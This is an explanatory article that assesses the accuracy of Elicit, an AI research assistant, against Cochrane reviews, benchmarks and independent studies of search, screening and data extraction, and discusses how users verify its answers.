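In extraction, Elicit scored 94% on 128 gold-standard answers, or about 120 correct. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 88 to 97%. The grader adds more uncertainty, because it had agreed with people only 89% of the time in earlier tests. At that rate, people would disagree with about 14 of its 128 verdicts. If the grader had passed all 14 of those answers, accuracy by human judgement would be about 83%. Accuracy would be at most about 95%, because the grader marked only about eight answers wrong, and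 the other six disagreements would have to be over answers it had passed. Elicit's figure is near the top of that range. The grader may have done better than before, since Elicit now gave it both the gold standard and the full paper, which Elicit had found more trustworthy than using either alone.

### Testing against Cochrane reviews

In May 2026 Elicit published a much larger evaluation using reviews from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. Elicit gave the total as 994 reviews, though no single stage used that many. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, gives the sample used for each figure. It calls the product only "an AI tool", but the results match Elicit's own and four of the eight authors work at Elicit. The other four work at the drug company Pfizer.

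| Stage | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 95.0% of included studies found | 7,532 studies from 888 reviews |
| Abstract screening | 96.9% sensitivity, 92.5% specificity | 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant papers from 108 reviews |
| Full-text screening | 99.5% sensitivity, 70.1% specificity | 377 papers from 74 reviews |
| Data extraction | 95.6% accuracy | 319 questions from 28 reviews |

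In the example of 10,000 abstracts, screening at the rounded rates of 97% and 93% keeps 194 relevant papers, loses 6 and wrongly keeps 686, so 22% of the papers kept are relevant. Tang and colleagues reported a higher precision, 70.1%, because about 15% of the papers in their test were relevant, compared with 2% in the example. A reviewer with a broad search should expect precision closer to 22%.

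Elicit compared these results with those of pairs of human reviewers, who it said achieve 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity on abstracts. In the same example, a pair would miss only 4 relevant papers but let through 3,038 irrelevant ones. They may let some of these through deliberately, since people often keep a doubtful abstract until they can read the full text.

The rise in sensitivity since 2025 is probably due more to changes in the test than to improvements in the tool. This time the software used each Cochrane review's own eligibility criteria, which removed the main source of the earlier misses. The new figure of 96.9% is barely above the 96.4% that Elicit had estimated for correct criteria. Specificity rose far more, but the irrelevant papers now came from reconstructed searches of MEDLINE, a medical database, so the two results cannot be used to measure how much the screening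 itself improved.

The full-text figure is based on very few errors. The published rates imply that the tool missed one of about 213 relevant papers and kept 49 of about 164 irrelevant ones. Extraction covered only the studies' methods, participants and interventions, not the numerical results that a reviewer needs to calculate a treatment's effect. A misplaced decimal point in those results could change the conclusion.

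The search figure is an average across reviews, most of which reached 100%, so the misses were concentrated in the rest. Search accuracy also depends heavily on the task and on how many results are counted. In July 2026 Elicit tested its search on 5,486 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark in which experts list papers sufficient to answer each question. The search found 60.3% of those papers in its first 50 results and 70.8% in its first 200. That was the best of the six systems tested, but well short of 95%. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, an outside study of four reviews, found an average sensitivity of 37.9%.

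Losses also add up from one stage to the next. If the stages fail independently, the Cochrane rates imply that about 92% of the relevant studies remain after search and both rounds of screening. Elicit recommends running keyword searches as well, which can recover some of the missing 8%.

Published decisions are a good standard because experts made them by a documented procedure, without Elicit in mind. Comparing Elicit with them measures how often it agrees with the experts, but not who was right when they differ. If the reviewers wrongly excluded a trial, Elicit's score drops for including it. If they never found a trial, it is missing from their list of included studies, so Elicit gets no credit for finding it. The reviews are also open access, so the underlying models may have been trained on them, an advantage that a reviewer with a new question cannot count on.

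### Choosing a model

Elicit uses such tests to decide whether to change its product. Before it replaced its search engine in 2026, it compared the old and new versions on 399 customer searches. GPT-5.5 chose the more relevant paper from each pair without being told which version had found it. The new search scored 54.1%, where 50% would mean no preference, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 56.4%. The improvement, as judged by GPT-5.5, is small but probably not due to chance.

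Reports are harder to compare because two good ones may share few sentences. In March 2025, Elicit paid 17 researchers with doctorates to grade reports in their own fields. They gave Elicit's reports an average of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for ChatGPT's Deep Research and 6.8 for a smaller rival, Undermind. Checking every claim was impractical, so each researcher checked the five most important. Several tools did about as well as Elicit on those claims. Elicit acknowledged that payment, or seeing its reports improve over several rounds, might have influenced the graders.

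By the end of that year Elicit was measuring how well a report's claims were supported. *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5*, an Elicit post from December 2025, compared that Anthropic model with its predecessor for this task, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus supported 62% of its claims well and 31% poorly, while Sonnet supported 54% well and 40% poorly. Opus also wrote about 20% fewer claims, so for every 100 claims in a Sonnet report, an Opus report would have about 80. About 25 of those would be poorly supported, compared with 40 for Sonnet, but only about 50 would be well supported, compared with 54. Staff who read five reports closely found that both models reached the same conclusions.

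Opus was 96.5% accurate at extraction, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 89.4% accurate. The gap was smaller on a stricter measure, which required an answer to be accurate, supported and direct. Opus scored 76% on it and Gemini 71%. About a fifth of Opus's answers were therefore accurate but poorly supported or indirect, which is a serious shortcoming because Elicit asks readers to check its sources. Elicit did not say how many answers it tested or which model graded them, and an Anthropic model might have favoured Opus.

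Gemini did slightly better than Opus on support alone, Elicit's measure of hallucination, but Elicit still chose Opus. Three days after Opus was released, Elicit told customers that its paid plans were using it.

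## How users and outside researchers check Elicit's answers

In 2024, Elicit described two ways for users to check the answers in its table of papers and questions. A small flag marks low-confidence answers, so users can scan the table for them and perhaps reword the question. Clicking on a cell shows the passages that support its answer, in context in the paper. The flags are useful only if flagged answers are wrong more often than the rest, and Elicit gave no figures on that.

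In 2026 Elicit added more of these records to meet PRISMA 2020, a guideline on what a systematic review has to report. Each screening decision now comes with supporting quotes, and each exclusion with a reason. Extracted values link to tables and figures as well as to text, and the software keeps a list of the searches it has run. A second person can challenge one exclusion without redoing the whole screening. If Elicit rejected a trial because its patients were too young, that person should be able to check the decision in seconds by reading the quoted age range.

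### A source is not an explanation

A quote shows what in the paper supports an answer, but not how the model arrived at it. Elicit also displays a short written explanation with each answer, which appears to describe the model's reasoning. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested how stable these explanations are. They ran the same prompts on the same papers from two user accounts and compared 536 pairs of answers. The extracted values were identical in 476 pairs (89%), but the reasoning matched in only 158 (29%) and the quotes in 200 (37%). Their abstract says 46% of quotes matched, but that appears to be the share that differed.

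Some of this variation is harmless. A paper may give its sample size in both the abstract and the methods section, and either sentence would do as a source. Reasoning that made the same point in different words also counted as a mismatch. But it is a mistake to read the displayed reasoning as a log of the model's work, because a second run would usually have produced different text for the same answer.

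The quotes themselves are nearly always genuine. Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, searched each paper for the passages that Elicit and two set-ups of GPT-4 Turbo had returned. The automatic search failed to find 29 of them, but the team found 28 of those by hand.

Elicit can support a wrong answer with a genuine quote. Lagisz and colleagues saw numerous cases in which Elicit treated a mention of ethics approval as evidence that the researchers had registered their study plan in advance. Only a reader who knows that ethics approval and registration are different will notice the error.

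Elicit's answers did not become more accurate when more of them had supporting quotes. In the first run, 72 of the 536 answers had no supporting quote. Elicit switched all users to its high-accuracy mode in May 2025, and when Lagisz and colleagues repeated the test that June, only 2 answers had no quote. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, though the drop may be due to chance.

### Which papers reach the table

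Quotes don't help with a paper that the search never found. A traditional keyword search for "(iron OR ferrous) AND fatigue" returns every record that contains "fatigue" and either "iron" or "ferrous". Repeating the search in the same database gives the same list, apart from records added or changed since. But the search misses a paper that uses "tiredness" instead of "fatigue", unless the searcher included that word too.

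Semantic search matches papers to a question by meaning. A model typically turns the question and each paper into lists of numbers, and the software ranks the papers by how close their numbers are to the question's. This can find the paper on tiredness. However, the ranking depends on the model, and a cut-off determines which papers make the list. The company can change both. A reader can't learn from a log of the query why one paper came 480th and another 520th. Elicit concedes that semantic search is less transparent and less reproducible than keyword search, and it now offers both. It suggests starting with several keyword searches, which others can repeat, and adding a semantic search to catch important papers they missed.

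The ranking can also affect which side of a dispute a user sees. In the 2022 question session, Brady said the team was thinking about one-sided evidence as a potential harm of Elicit. He thought some people end up with it by accident because good reasoning is slow and difficult, though he expected professional researchers, the first intended users, to be fairly resistant to this. To help people who might, Elicit had a feature called "possible critiques", which looked for papers with different conclusions and showed any it found when a user opened a paper's details. Elicit displayed citation counts but did not rank highly cited papers higher, so that relevant work by lesser-known authors had a chance of being seen.

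He was less hopeful about people who look for support for a view they already hold. He thought Elicit might give them a slight advantage over other tools for now, but probably not in the longer term, because other search tools that use language models would be just as useful to them. He took some comfort in the thought that better tools would also make misleading arguments easier to expose. The critiques do little about such users, who can ignore them. The newer search records may do more, because they let an outsider see when a reviewer searched only for a treatment's benefits.

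Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested how many relevant papers Elicit finds. In February and March 2025, they entered one question for each of four finished reviews, two of them from Cochrane, into Elicit's paid Review mode. Elicit returned the 500 papers it ranked most relevant and then screened them. Lau and Golder edited the screening criteria to match those of each original review.

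| Review | Papers in the original review | Among Elicit's 500 results | Kept after screening | Eligible papers only Elicit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| Value for money of physical activity schemes | 50 | 23 | 12 | 1 |
| Drugs in fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

Elicit's average sensitivity was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the traditional searches. Elicit's figure was 37.9% in what seems to be an earlier version of the study. The traditional searches had a built-in advantage, since the list of eligible papers was made up of the papers they had found plus 11 that Elicit added. Those additions matter because experienced searchers had missed them. The four added to the fertility review were all absent from the two main medical databases.

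Lau and Golder were impressed by Elicit's precision, which averaged 41.8% against 7.55% for the traditional searches. But they calculated Elicit's precision after it had screened the papers, and compared it with the precision of traditional searches before screening. Before screening, 115 of Elicit's 2,000 results were eligible, or about 6%, which is no better than the traditional average.

The gap between Lau and Golder's 39.5% and the 95% that Elicit reports for its own search is also smaller than it looks, because Elicit's figure covers only the search while theirs includes papers lost in screening. Before screening, Elicit had found 104 of the 195 original papers, or 53%. For the two Cochrane reviews, the kind Elicit used to test itself, it had found 56 of 89, or 63%.

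The 500-paper limit probably explains much of the rest. Of the 91 papers that Elicit failed to find, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searched, so many of them may have ranked too low. Elicit now lets a reviewer gather up to 40,000 papers, and it replaced its search engine in 2026. The wording of the questions may also have mattered. The vaping query asked for reviews that "comprehensively document" short-term and long-term risks, which could have lowered the ranking of reviews that covered a single harm. Rerunning the same four questions on the current version, first with 500 results and then with 5,000, would show how much the new search engine and the higher limit each help.

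During screening, Elicit rejected 34 of the 104 relevant papers it had found, so it kept 67%, far below the 94 to 97% in the company's own tests. It excluded some papers because their publication year was uncertain, but let through nine published before 2015, which the criteria ruled out. One paper appeared twice in the results with scores of 4.8 and 4.1, so Elicit included one copy and excluded the other. Lau and Golder could find these faults because Elicit displays its rating on every criterion. They could not inspect the search in the same way, and concluded that a review could not use Elicit as its main search because standard guidance requires a search that others can repeat.

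Reviewers seem to be following that advice. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review from October 2026, used Elicit for a quick overview and planned conventional searches to extend it. In one search, Elicit ranked 5,000 records and selected 20 for full-text screening, but it couldn't access the full text of ten. A reviewer checked all 20 and fetched six of the missing texts that looked relevant. None of the six met all the criteria, though three were useful as background.

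### Outside tests of extraction

Once a paper is in the table, Elicit more often leaves information out than makes it up. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit and ChatGPT in July 2024 on 30 articles from three systematic reviews. They asked each tool about the participants, the study design and the review's main outcome, then compared the answers with data that two people had extracted independently. Elicit scored 92% and ChatGPT 89%, a difference that could be due to chance. The marking was a little generous, because an answer that lacked one data point still passed. Elicit's answers were complete and correct in 80 of 90 cases (89%), and ChatGPT's in 76 (84%).

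Of Elicit's ten faulty answers, six left something out and four contained something false, including values that appeared nowhere in the article. Eight concerned the main outcome, and none concerned the study design. Elicit tended to make mistakes when reading tables, while ChatGPT tended to make them when reading ordinary text.

Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found the same pattern in 20 randomised trials, which they ran through Elicit in August and September 2024. They compared Elicit's answers on seven facts per trial with summaries that trained reviewers had written for a nursing website. Elicit's answers contradicted the reviewers' in only 4.3% of cases, but in 45.7% they agreed in part and lacked important details. Elicit gave more information than the reviewers about study design for all 20 trials,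 but less about the effects of the treatment for 19.

Bianchi and colleagues acknowledged that a shorter answer is not always worse, since two careful people may also choose different details. They used a small convenience sample, and Elicit could not read figures at the time. The study had no specific funding, and they declared no conflicts of interest.

For the fisheries study, a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 11 questions about each of 33 papers in January 2024. Most of the questions were open-ended, such as how a community makes decisions about its fishery. The graders knew whether each answer came from a person or an AI, but not which AI. Elicit quotes the 2024 preprint as finding that Elicit's answers were consistently better than GPT-4 Turbo's and that its rate of false negatives was negligible, meaning that it hardly ever failed to answer when the paper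 contained an answer.

A tool can achieve that by answering nearly every question. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the preprint also reported 27% false positives, presumably answers to questions that the human readers thought the paper did not address. Elicit left that figure out of its summary. Some of the false positives may have been correct, since the team found cases where the AI caught details that a person missed.

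The best result comes from VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used Elicit to expand a review of educational interventions from 50 papers to 550. The firm compared Elicit's answers with experts' manual extraction and counted 1,502 correct and 9 incorrect, or 99.4% accuracy. Elicit published the count in a customer story, but its summary omits which questions the firm asked and whether incomplete answers counted as correct. By the standard of Bianchi and colleagues, the treatment of incomplete answers could greatly change the result.

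Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, measured Elicit's accuracy at 81.4% on 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Human reviewers scored 86.7% on the same material. The difference was not statistically significant by their test, though it would be if all 602 answers were independent.

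Lagisz and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were much more accurate than Elicit on 208 simpler facts, such as whether a paper declared conflicts of interest. Two human extractors disagreed on 1.9% of them, while Elicit was wrong on 10.6%. The company gave the team free accounts but took no part in designing the study. The study also showed that Elicit's accuracy depends heavily on how questions are worded. The team reworded each question until Elicit answered it correctly for at least seven of eight papers, and gave up on 20 of 90 questions after five attempts. Of the 70 that passed, only 48 did as well on eight new papers. A question that works on a few papers is therefore likely to do somewhat worse when a user applies it to hundreds.

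### The noninferiority trial

In 2026 Elicit also cited a preprint of a randomised noninferiority trial in which Elicit's hallucination rate of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a tolerable margin, which the researchers fix in advance. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because small trials often fail to detect even large differences.

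Suppose people and Elicit each supplied half of the 5,100 data points, and 1.0% of each half were hallucinations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.55 percentage points either side of zero. Elicit would pass if the allowed margin were one percentage point but fail if it were half a point. The interval would be wider if errors tended to cluster in the same difficult papers.

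Elicit did not state the margin in its announcement or name the people who ran and funded the trial, so the result cannot yet count as independent evidence. The result also covers only hallucinations. Most of the faults that Bianchi and colleagues found were omissions, and an answer can leave out a detail without containing anything false.

### What a human check costs

Linked quotes should make it easy to catch an invented or mislabelled number, because the reader can compare it with the source in a few seconds. They help much less with omissions. If Elicit reports two of a trial's three side effects, the quotes will support both, and the reader has to go through the paper to find the third. By this reasoning, the quotes would have made only four of the ten faulty answers in the comparison with ChatGPT easy to catch.

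The results of a study need this fuller check most, and studies of other tools also support this. In 2024, *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested several models on sepsis trials, and even the best made errors in one in five outcome cells. *Fit for purpose* (2026) compared Claude with Nested Knowledge, a specialised review tool. Nested Knowledge got 79.6% of the data on treatment effects right and Claude 68.3%, but the scores fell to 39.3% and 19.4% once the researchers counted subgroups that the tools had left out. Elicit can now read tables and figures, which it could not do in some earlier tests, so its accuracy on such data may have improved, but the company's 2026 accuracy test did not cover that data.

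Several of the teams suggest using Elicit as a second extractor. One person and Elicit each extract the data, and somebody looks at the disagreements. *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026) describes a review that worked this way, in which eight human reviewers and Elicit used the same criteria and form.

The best reason to trust this arrangement is that whenever Elicit and the human reviewer agreed in Hilkenmeier and colleagues' study, they were right. Every mistake therefore showed up as a disagreement. Elicit made about 112 mistakes and the human about 80, so someone would have had to resolve between 112 and 192 of the 602 data points, depending on how many of the mistakes were on the same data points. Using Elicit this way saves most of a second reviewer's work, but the first reviewer still has to read every paper.

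It takes less work to have the AI extract everything and a person verify it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) tested this method with Claude in six ongoing reviews, and blinded judges decided which answers were correct. The results, listed by the MIDAS Network, cover 9,341 data points from 63 studies. The AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for the human-only method, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The test did not involve Elicit, so it did not measure how much time Elicit's linked quotes save.

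The only evidence of how users check Elicit's answers is testimony. Farhad Shokraneh, a review methodologist whom Elicit quotes as a satisfied user, reports checking every data point against the text and finishing a rapid review of more than 100 studies in a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than five minutes per study.

The researchers in these tests set out to compare Elicit's answers with human ones, but a user with a deadline and a thousand completed cells has less reason to check them. None of the studies measured how often ordinary users open the quotes, or whether they open them more often for flagged answers. Elicit is best placed to find out, because users open the quotes by clicking on its website.
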